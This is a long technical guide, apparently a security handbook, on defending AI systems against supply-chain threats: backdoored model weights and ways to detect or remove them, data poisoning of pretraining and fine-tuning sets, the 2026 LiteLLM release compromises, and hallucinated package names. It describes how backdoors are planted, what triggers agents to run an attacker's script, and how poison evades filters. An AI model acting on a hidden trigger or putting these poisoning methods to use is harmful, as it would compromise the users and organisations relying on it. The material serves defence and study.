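|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 135 | 4,485 | 16,384 |
| Llama 2 13B | 117 | 4,276 | 13,658 |
| Llama 3 8B | 153 | 8,349 | 15,566 |
| Mistral 7B | 125 | 9,636 | 16,384 |

Without the trigger, the models with the changed objective wrote 133 to 164 tokens on average, and their quality ratings were within 0.2 points of those for the unpoisoned versions. An output cap would limit the resources these attacks use, but the user would still get a useless answer.

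A cap on output tokens does not help when an agent gets stuck while using a tool. Gao and colleagues trained two coding agents to write an endless loop when they saw the trigger, and both did so in every test. In 90% and 100% of triggered tests, agents that controlled an operating system ran a command that waits for almost 28 hours, although this required poisoning 20% of the training data. Such a command is only a few tokens long, so the tool needs its own time limit.

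Sponge poisoning originally made neural networks use more energy by preventing the hardware from skipping unnecessary calculations. In language models, it lengthens the output. Zhang and colleagues also describe BitHydra, which raises costs by flipping individual bits in the weights. If an attacker changes the bits in a running server's memory, the file on disk will still match its recorded hash.

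Backdoors that cause very long answers leave evidence in usage records. An operator can collect the requests that reached the output cap and look for a phrase that is common among them but rare elsewhere. This finds the trigger only after someone has used it, but a few dozen such requests may be enough.

### Looking for an unknown trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a backdoor scanner that needs no information about the trigger or its effect. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples used to plant the backdoor.

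1. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 combinations of settings.
2. It searches the outputs for strings that keep recurring.
3. It adds pieces of these strings to ordinary prompts. A piece gets a high rank if the model processes it largely separately from the rest of the prompt, and if the output becomes more predictable and differs from the usual answer.
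4. It tests the ten highest-ranked pieces and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed message, and five of the six whose backdoor produced insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

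The scanner's coverage is narrow because it needs the weights and works best when both the trigger and the output are fixed. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorization in their own backdoored model. The scanner might also miss some denial-of-service backdoors. To avoid meaningless results, its ranking penalizes strings that make a model repeat a single token, and some denial-of-service triggers do this. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this kind of backdoor.

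Hughes and colleagues tried a more direct search. They added about 24,000 different tokens, one at a time, to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they caused a particular bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings. The search takes about 3.6 million answers per model, and the defender has to know which behaviour to look for.

The result is also optimistic because the researchers always included the trigger among the candidates. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would contain a particular token less than a fifth of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would solve this for single-token triggers, but not for phrases.

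False alarms were common. On one Qwen model, 97% of random tokens made a safety classifier give the wrong answer, so the trigger did not stand out. Methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger produced strings that would make many models misbehave, with or without a backdoor, and never found the real trigger.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examined the weights without running the model. The method identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but only in two small models, GPT-2-medium and SmolLM2-360M. When Khilar trained eight models to evade it, the trigger no longer came first in the overall ranking. Weight scans for adapters may have a similar weakness, since Li and colleagues found that their malicious adapters had weight statistics close to those of harmless ones.

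### Comparing models and monitoring their activity

If a trusted model is available, a team can look for prompts that it and the suspect model process differently. Any fine-tuning causes many such differences, so Haselhorst and colleagues first train the trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns the harmless changes but not the backdoor. The remaining differences should then be largest for prompts related to the trigger.

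The result is a ranked list for a person to read. Haselhorst and colleagues scored the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. The ranking for one backdoored Llama 2 model scored 0.91, compared with 0.31 for a random order, while the ranking for another scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17. The method cannot identify a subject that is missing from the test prompts. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That assumption is plausible for a trigger about Harry Potter, but less so for an arbitrary string.

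A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, can detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly good separation in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using triggers the researchers already knew.

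These figures are not detection rates for downloaded models. A probe reacts when a trigger appears, so it is more useful for monitoring a live service than for testing a model before deployment. It may also measure the wrong signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches from English to French after a trigger. Language probes still classified the model's internal activity as English through most of the later layers.

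| Method | What the defender needs | Results | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | Weights | 36 of 41 fixed-message backdoors; 5 of 6 for insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Hughes and colleagues' token search | The model, and the behaviour to look for | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings | Many tokens in models that misbehave easily |
| Khilar's weight analysis | Weights, without running the model | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models | The 14 successes do not measure these |
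| Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison | Weights and a trusted model | A ranked list, better than chance | No fixed threshold, so no single rate |
| Probes | Internal activity while the trigger is present | AUROC above 99% in controlled models | Depend on the threshold |

### Removing a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether safety training removes backdoors. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove them. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist inputs that cause bad behaviour, also made the backdoors harder to detect. Further safety training is therefore not a reliable way to remove backdoors from downloaded weights.

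More specialised methods have since had some success. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to resist it. This improved the removal of hidden behaviour in the tested models, even when the trigger was unknown.

Hughes and colleagues got mixed results from pruning, which deletes part of a network. Removing half the attention heads cut the success rate of backdoors that bypass refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that made answers negative, removing 90% of the network ruined the model and made the unwanted behaviour more frequent.

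For most teams, it is better to discard a suspicious model and start again from the developer's verified release. Repair makes sense mainly when the model contains expensive training that the team cannot repeat. Even then, a repaired model that no longer responds to a known trigger may still respond to another.

### Demonstrations and real cases

All the attacks above are laboratory demonstrations. Some backdoored weights are public, but researchers released them without hiding the backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two such models from Hugging Face. The language-switching one, Gaperon-8B, has a harmless Latin trigger that was planted during its original training. Haselhorst and colleagues examined public Qwen and DeepSeek models for censorship of political subjects. Such censorship depends on the topic, but it is not evidence that an outsider tampered with the weights.

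None of these experiments involved a backdoor that a criminal had put in the weights of a public model, so they cannot show whether any exist. The Malspark scan of Hugging Face cannot show this either, because it did not test weights for backdoors. Malicious code and templates have repeatedly turned up on hubs, so a team with limited time should check for those first.

An organisation that tests downloaded weights should test them with the same quantization and adapters it will deploy. The test prompts can include conditions that an attacker might choose, such as next year's date, the organisation's name, its competitors and the languages its customers use. Testing fifty conditions with 200 prompts each requires 10,000 answers. This will not find a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary phrase, but it is much more likely than 10,000 random questions to find one aimed at the organisation.

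## Checking datasets before training on them

An organisation that trains a model, or fine-tunes a downloaded one, can accidentally give it a backdoor if the training data contains poisoned examples. A dataset can also contain a script that attacks the machine that opens it, before training starts. These dangers need separate checks, because removing the scripts leaves false or malicious text in place, and reading the text does not reveal what a script will do.

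### Datasets that run code

Many datasets on Hugging Face used to come with a loading script, a Python program that downloaded the raw files and arranged them into rows. Hugging Face's datasets library ran this script on the user's machine. An error message quoted in the forum thread *HF auto train dataset load_metric error* shows that the library would not load SQuAD, a popular set of reading questions, until the user set trust_remote_code to true. The message included an instruction to read the code first. This safeguard had the same weakness as the setting for model code.

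Version 4.0.0 of the library no longer supports loading scripts. Its error message recommends a standard format such as Parquet, which stores tables of data without executable code. The hub also switched off its dataset preview for repositories with scripts because, according to a reply in *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, "some people were abusing it".

The ban fails when people return to an older version of the library. After the change, NelsonGc reported in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError* that GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, would no longer load, and was told that nobody had yet had time to convert it. A user in this position may well follow the advice in *Cannot load Conll2003* to install version 3.6.0 or earlier, which restores support for the scripts. Another suggestion in that thread is to use a converted copy from another account, which is safer to open,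 but the team has to check who made it and whether the rows match the original. If no converted copy exists, the team can convert the dataset to Parquet on an isolated machine, as it would convert a pickle.

A dataset without a script can still be dangerous if the software that processes it treats its configuration as instructions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran their code this way. Hugging Face has closed the routes they used, but a company that accepts uploads from customers may have similar weaknesses in its own software. Such a company should treat configuration values as plain text and process unfamiliar datasets on a machine that holds no keys.

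Elastic, a security software company, recommends watching for data-processing programs that unexpectedly start a command shell or a download tool. Converting a table rarely requires either. Malicious commands started this way run under the processing service's own account, so a search for unfamiliar users would probably miss them.

### How outsiders get material into training data

Large image datasets are often just lists of links and captions, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive or legally risky. Each user downloads the images, sometimes years after someone compiled the list. By then, some of the domain names in the links have expired. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can buy these names and put different images at the old addresses.

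At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The table gives minimum estimates of the share of each dataset that $1,000 could buy, and the last column multiplies that share by the dataset's size.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Images buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
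| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |

The researchers bought a few of the domains for each dataset and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no images to these users. To measure the effect, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time.

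The publisher can defend against this by listing a SHA-256 hash of every image, so that the download program can discard any image that has changed. Six of the datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. But websites also resize and re-encode images for ordinary reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, an older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the images still available, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A looser hash that ignores small changes would keep more, but an attacker can design an image to pass it.

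Text from Wikipedia has a different weakness, because developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. The English snapshot copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could usually estimate to within about 30 minutes when a particular article would be copied, and make a harmful edit just before. Even if editors removed the edit an hour later, it would stay in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, and for a median of 8.2% in other languages. The estimate leaves out account blocks and limits on editing, which would stop an attack on that scale, but an attacker may need only a few hundred articles.

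Copying Wikipedia articles in random order would make it harder to predict when each one will be copied. Waiting a day before finalizing the snapshot, and applying any corrections made in the meantime, would help more, because about 50% of reverted edits are reverted within five minutes and 90% within a day. A team that uses Wikipedia can do something similar by comparing its snapshot with the next one and dropping passages that editors quickly removed.

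Most web text comes from neither expired domains nor Wikipedia. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined public comment sections, where anyone with an automated posting tool can add text to other people's pages. They estimated the chance that a comment reaches the training data by multiplying three probabilities:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

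The factors are the share of crawled pages with comments, the share of comments that survive text extraction, and the share of those pages that pass the quality filters. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a dataset. Only about 6,500 of the pages tried would have a comment section, so the attacker would post far fewer than 190,000 comments. However, Graf and colleagues simulated the attack by replacing existing comments in stored pages, so their estimate doesn't account for new comments that a spam filter or moderator would delete.

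In 2023, Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks through expired domains and found none. Deliberately misleading material has since reached public web archives by other means. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that opponents of AI use against the programs that collect training data. Some trap these programs in an endless maze of generated pages, and one, Poison Fountain, gives them text and code with deliberate errors. The paper reports 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use to build their datasets, and one page in FineWeb, a ready-made training dataset. These tools aim to waste resources or lower quality, so the documents are not evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor this way.

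### How many documents an attack needs

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data. If an attack always needed 0.1% of the data, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

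Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 such documents through the training data and repeated each setting three times, training 72 models in total. They measured perplexity, or how unpredictable the output was, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

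With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. An average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives these shares:

- **600 million parameters:** 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%, or one token in 29,000.
- **13 billion parameters:** 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%, or one token in 619,000.

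If the attack had needed the same share at both sizes, the larger model would have required about 5,400 documents.

The 250 documents made the models produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and easy to notice, but the result is often quoted as if they could make any model do anything. The largest model was small by current standards, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor survived the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

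A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download a script from the attacker and run it.

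The most effective trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. With this trigger, the largest agent, which has 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. Scores on ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor.

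The most effective poisoned documents were ordinary prose, such as a technical note that mentioned the rule in passing. Imitations of conversations with an agent reached only 3.2% with the same file-path trigger. This is bad for defenders, because a filter can look for misplaced conversations more easily than for one false statement in a plausible document.

But 0.1% of this dataset is about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string. These contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the poisoned text in the gibberish experiment, but the agent produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and they did not try the file-path trigger with so few documents. It still suggests that a model needs much more poisoned text to learn to run a command than to write gibberish. All three models trained on the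 same amount of text, so the experiment does not show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as datasets grow.

Graf and colleagues tested a subtler effect, a preference for one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This seems to contradict the finding that larger models are more vulnerable. The results may differ because ordinary fine-tuning affects how a model talks about familiar subjects but never includes a backdoor's trigger, so it doesn't correct the model's response to the trigger.

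| Experiment | Behaviour | Poisoned data | Largest model | Result after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | 13 billion parameters | Not tested |
| Hu and colleagues, file path | Running an attacker's script | About 500,000 documents | 4 billion | 92.7% of prompts, in 32 attempts |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string | Running an attacker's script | 2,500 documents | 4 billion | 1.4% of prompts, in 32 attempts |
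| Graf and colleagues | Preferring one company | 0.001–0.1% of tokens | 1.3 billion | Under 15% of the bias left at 709 million |

The figure of 250 documents also applies poorly to comment sections. The comments Graf and colleagues used averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. Matching the 420,000 poisoned tokens in the gibberish experiment would take about 8,400 such comments, but nobody has shown whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more.

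### Fine-tuning data and text from other models

Fine-tuning often uses only a few thousand examples, so each one has more influence, as in Gao and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o. Outsiders may also have easy access to the data, because companies collect examples from contractors, customers and public datasets.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the dataset. For Llama, this held even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A team that suspects part of its dataset is poisoned therefore gains little by adding clean data, and is better off removing the suspicious part.

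The small size also makes inspection practical. If 250 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a person who reads 120 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. However, the reader may not recognise a subtle example as poisoned, which is also a problem when testing a finished model.

Reading a dataset may not reveal that it is poisoned if another model wrote it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) builds on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to the trait. The poisoned data survived 11 dataset-level defences, including having another model paraphrase every example. The attack worked with different models producing the data and learning from it, and could also plant behaviour that appears only after a password. The researchers conclude that filtering needs to be combined with methods that examine a model's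 internals and with audits after training.

The most useful question to ask about synthetic data is who controlled the model that wrote it. A team can generate the examples itself, using a model it has verified and instructions it has saved. Someone else's synthetic dataset deserves about as much trust as someone else's fine-tuned model, even if every row looks harmless.

### What filters remove

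Developers of large models already filter web text, mainly to remove spam, duplicates and badly written pages. These filters do little against plausible errors. Zhang and colleagues found defects in 66.5% of the code samples from Poison Fountain, yet 93.6% of the samples passed the training data filters used for StarCoder2, a coding model. Real code from GitHub passed at almost the same rate, 95.0%. For pages from the crawler traps, a trivial change in punctuation raised the share that passed a text filter from 16.4% to 91.9%.

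A filter designed to find poisoned examples can do much better. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents one for images with captions and tests it on 19 poisoned datasets. The filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Three other filters removed between 7.4% and 46.9% of the poisoned examples.

| Filter | What researchers tested it on | Target removed | Other data removed |
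|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2's quality filters | Code from Poison Fountain | 6.4% | 5.0% of real code |
| Dolma 3's quality filters, tested by Graf and colleagues | Pages with poisoned comments | 94.5% | 92.8% of pages with ordinary comments |
| TraceGuard | Poisoned images with captions | 98.4% | 5.4% of clean examples |

Comparing the last two columns of the second row shows that the filters removed most pages with comments, poisoned or not, so the result is less impressive than it first looks.

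The common objection that no filter can find a few hundred documents among billions is true of human readers. If the 13-billion-parameter model's dataset had 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, someone would have to read about three million chosen at random for a 95% chance of seeing one of the 250.

A filter can discard a much larger group of documents that contains the poisoned ones, without identifying them individually. Nobody needs to review each decision, as they would with a security alarm. *DETER* (2026) gives an idea of how much data this approach discards, although its filter looks for medical texts rather than poison. To remove 99% of the medical texts, the filter had to discard 20% of all tokens, and fewer than half of the discarded documents were medical. Finding a topic is also easier than finding an attack whose form is unknown.

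Removing most of the poison may be enough when an attack needs a minimum number of documents. If a text filter caught 98.4% of poisoned documents, only four of 250 would remain, far below the 100 that failed in the gibberish experiment. But the attacker can add more. To leave 250 after filtering, they would need

250 ÷ (1 − 0.984) ≈ 15,600 documents

At the inclusion rate for comments, that would mean trying about 12 million pages. With a filter that catches 46.9%, about 470 documents would be enough. Filtering can make an attack much harder, but only if the filter still works when the attacker has tested the documents against it first. Hu and colleagues are pessimistic about this and recommend also restricting what an agent can do, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands.

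### The checks in order

The cheap checks come first, since they may rule out a dataset before anyone spends money on training.

1. **Check the source and licence.** Find out who collected the data, when, and who could have edited it. Confirm that the licence allows training, and remember that a licence for a list of links may not cover the linked material. For text from a model, ask which model wrote it and under what instructions. Prefer sources where an outsider cannot add material, and leave out any that the project does not need.

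2. **Compare hashes with the original list.** Discard files that do not match, or keep them apart until someone has examined them. If this would remove too much, look first at domains that have changed owners. Poison that was already there when the publisher made the list will still pass.

3. **Look for duplicates and outliers.** Search for near-identical documents from supposedly unrelated sources. Check unusually long answers, examples with no proper ending, and text that a language model finds extremely unpredictable. This should catch crude gibberish, but Hu and colleagues' varied, ordinary-looking documents would probably pass.

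4. **Search for repeated odd phrases.** Count short sequences of words or symbols and list those that are much more common than in a trusted dataset. Then read what follows each one, because a trigger may precede similar behaviour every time. A computer can do the counting even for a very large dataset. The method fails if the trigger is an ordinary phrase, and Hu and colleagues cite an attack in which the trigger never appears in the training data.

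5. **Do a small trial run.** Train a small model on the data and another without the suspicious source, and compare them using the tests for hidden behaviour in downloaded weights. For fine-tuning, include the whole dataset. A 1% sample would contain only two or three of 250 poisoned documents, too few to have an effect. A clean result is weak evidence for a larger model, since the file-path attack was seven times as successful at 4 billion parameters as at 0.6 billion.

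6. **Record every change.** Save the hashes before and after each step, the version and settings of each filter, how much it removed, and who approved the result. Give every example a label that leads back to its source, and note which models trained on which version of the dataset. If a source later turns out to be poisoned, the team can then find the affected models and retrain them without it.

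## Controlling the software around the model

A model with verified weights and clean training data still runs on other people's software, which usually changes far more often than the model does. A serving engine can read the weights and every conversation, and an agent's tools often have access to email or source code. Gateways are especially attractive to thieves because they hold the keys to many model services. LiteLLM, for example, lets programs use more than a hundred services through one interface, and a shared LiteLLM server keeps the keys for all of them in one database.

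Frequent updates also give attackers frequent opportunities. Between late March and late October 2026, LiteLLM went from version 1.82 to 1.107, rising by about one minor version every eight days. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week, and many of them always fetch the newest version.

Such software can leak access keys even without an attacker. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed a bug that could copy keys from users' requests into spending logs, where administrators could read them.

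### The attack of 21 October

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, writing with LiteLLM's director of security, describes how an attacker got the project to publish malware:

1. On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file on GitHub. It contained the master key to an experimental platform for coding agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
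2. On 10 October, the attacker used that key to enter the platform. The agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes, and the one stored there belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation. It gave the attacker control of every repository.
3. The attacker added automated jobs to internal repositories to extract the secrets stored there. These included the tokens of two engineers.
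4. LiteLLM publishes its software from a separate release repository. The attacker tried to make this repository take its source code from a malicious one, but could not get the change approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change anyway.
5. Normally, an engineer has to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, has to approve it. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week so that any two engineers could publish. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

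The official pipeline, which automatically builds and publishes the software, released version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM learned of the release shortly before 13:00, and the package was frozen on PyPI by 13:23. The container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, stayed online until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to them.

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) explains that the malicious code ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, browser passwords, tokens for AI tools and the provider keys in LiteLLM's database. It also installed a backdoor that checked hourly for more code to run.

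The package was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to figures from the cloud security company Wiz reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Park (2026) warns in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a Korean summary of the attack, that this count includes copies fetched by mirrors and automated caches. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials, the usual first step in LLMjacking. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

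### The March attack and the changes after it

The March attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. A group called TeamPCP had stolen an access token from the Trivy project. On 19 March, according to Akamai, the group used the token to put malicious code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of a ready-made Trivy step that projects add to their pipelines.

LiteLLM ran Trivy in its pipeline without specifying an exact version. All the steps in that pipeline shared one environment, which also held long-lived publishing credentials, according to the company founders' written version of a public meeting (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). The malicious Trivy scanner could therefore read the credentials. On 24 March, the attackers used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI.

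Dholakia and Jaff write that these versions were online for about 40 minutes, but PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time is more believable because, at the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, all installations of LiteLLM in 40 minutes would come to only about 68,000.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First way in | A compromised security scanner | A key that LiteLLM published by mistake in May |
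| How the attacker published | With stolen publishing credentials | Through the official pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads from PyPI | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official container images | Safe | Malicious |

Stolen credentials can cause harm long after a package has been removed. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the March versions of LiteLLM may have exposed credentials from 2,500 organisations. The same month, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that data from the affected organisations had leaked online.

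The attackers' aims also seem to have differed. According to Trend Micro, TeamPCP's campaign did not specifically target AI systems. It reached LiteLLM through tools that many developers use. The attacker in October searched LiteLLM's internal systems mainly for keys to model services.

After the March incident, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline. It put the stages in separate environments, moved releases to their own repository and started signing container images. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, in which the registry gives the official pipeline short-lived credentials instead of a permanent token. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced the first release from the new pipeline, version 1.83.0, on 30 March.

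With these changes, the malicious scanner in the March attack would have had much less chance of finding a publishing credential, and a stolen one would soon have expired. But the October attacker controlled the official pipeline, so the short-lived credentials were issued for the attacker's release.

### Which protections would have worked

The table shows the steps of the October attack, from the exposed key to the theft of users' data. The first four protections were LiteLLM's responsibility, and its users can apply the last three.

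| Weakness | Protection | Likely effect in October |
|---|---|---|
| The exposed key still worked after 136 days | Revoking it immediately, or replacing all keys every 90 days | The attacker could not have entered the platform with it |
| An experimental platform held the owner's token | A separate account that can only propose changes to a few repositories | The attacker could not have changed the release repository |
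| The owner could switch off restrictions | An alarm that goes to several people | Staff might have stopped the release |
| Two stolen tokens were enough to publish | Approval on a physical device | A delay, because the owner's token could remove this rule too |
| Users installed the newest version automatically | A fixed version with a recorded hash | Safe, unless someone updated during the attack |
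| Users installed a version only minutes old | A three-day waiting period | Safe, if the rule also covered container images |
| The malware could contact any address | A list of permitted outbound addresses | The malware would have run but could not have sent its data to the attacker's site |

Revoking the key would have been the simplest fix. Rotating keys every 90 days would also have worked, though regular rotation is often a weak protection. It would have disabled the key by 25 August, more than six weeks before the attacker used it. Better secret scanning would have added little, because the LiteLLM team already knew that the key had leaked.

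The narrow token is probably the more dependable protection, because it works even if nobody notices a leak. The agents only needed to propose code changes. If their token had allowed only that, the attacker could still have proposed malicious code, but it would have needed an engineer's approval.

Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the physical approval rule, so relaxing that rule may not have been the decisive mistake. Wang believes the attacker used two engineers' identities to avoid attracting attention. A physical device can stop someone with an owner's token only if that token cannot change the approval rule. Two-factor login has a similar limitation, because GitHub had issued the stolen tokens after the second login step and did not ask for that step again before sensitive actions.

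Users could protect themselves with a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` does not create one, because it records versions without hashes. Container images also need to be pinned by hash, because labels such as "latest" were changed to point to the malicious image in October.

LiteLLM said that users of its official container image were safe in March because the image pinned the versions of its components. In October, the image itself was malicious, so a team that had relied on LiteLLM's pinning would have needed to pin versions itself.

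The best way to restrict outbound traffic is with an allow-list, a short list of permitted addresses. The malware sent its data to litellm.dev, a domain registered eight days before the attack. A person reading the logs could easily mistake it for the real site, litellm.ai, but an allow-list would block it. The backdoor also read a file on GitHub to learn which server to contact next. An allow-list that included GitHub would have let that request through but blocked the connection to the server.

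### Why valid signatures did not help

LiteLLM's pipeline signed the October release as usual. As with models, a signature shows who published a file, and this release came from the real publisher. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the March package also passed the standard integrity checks, because the attackers had published it with legitimate credentials.

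LiteLLM replaced its signing key after the October attack and, since mid-November, has signed releases without a stored key. Keyless signing would not have stopped the malicious October release, because the official pipeline would have signed it either way.

Comparing a package with its public source code is more promising. Singh did this and found that a settings file in the October package had a line that appeared in no public version of the source. The line added a folder of malware during the build. But the comparison also turned up other discrepancies. The release label pointed to code marked as version 1.108.0, and four other files had small changes that also appear in legitimate releases. A tool that rejected any package that differed from its source would therefore have rejected clean versions of LiteLLM too. For the comparison to work automatically, the project would have to make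 its builds reproducible, so that the same source always produces the same package.

### Packages that coding models invent

Coding models sometimes recommend a package that does not exist. An attacker can use this to spread malware without breaking into any existing project. The attacker asks a model many common programming questions, notes the invented package names and registers one of them with malicious code inside. A developer who later follows the same recommendation installs the malware.

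In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. They used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, and the figure for open models was 21.7%. The models invented more than 205,000 different package names.

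To exploit a package name that a model has invented, an attacker needs the model to invent it again. When the researchers repeated a set of prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time, so an attacker could find many useful names with very few queries. The models in the study are now old, and current ones may well make fewer mistakes. But coding agents have become more common, and an agent that can install packages may install one before anyone reads its name.

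Lanyado (2024), in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, tested whether a package with a name invented by models would get any downloads. Models had often recommended installing "huggingface-cli", although PyPI had no package of that name. Lanyado registered an empty one, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. A public project from Alibaba included the wrong name in its installation instructions, so a model's mistake can spread into documents that people trust.

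A lock file does not help when someone first adds an invented package, because it records the hash of the malicious file. A three-day waiting period helps only if someone reports the package within that time, and an attacker can register a name months in advance. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, so its staff cannot examine each one closely.

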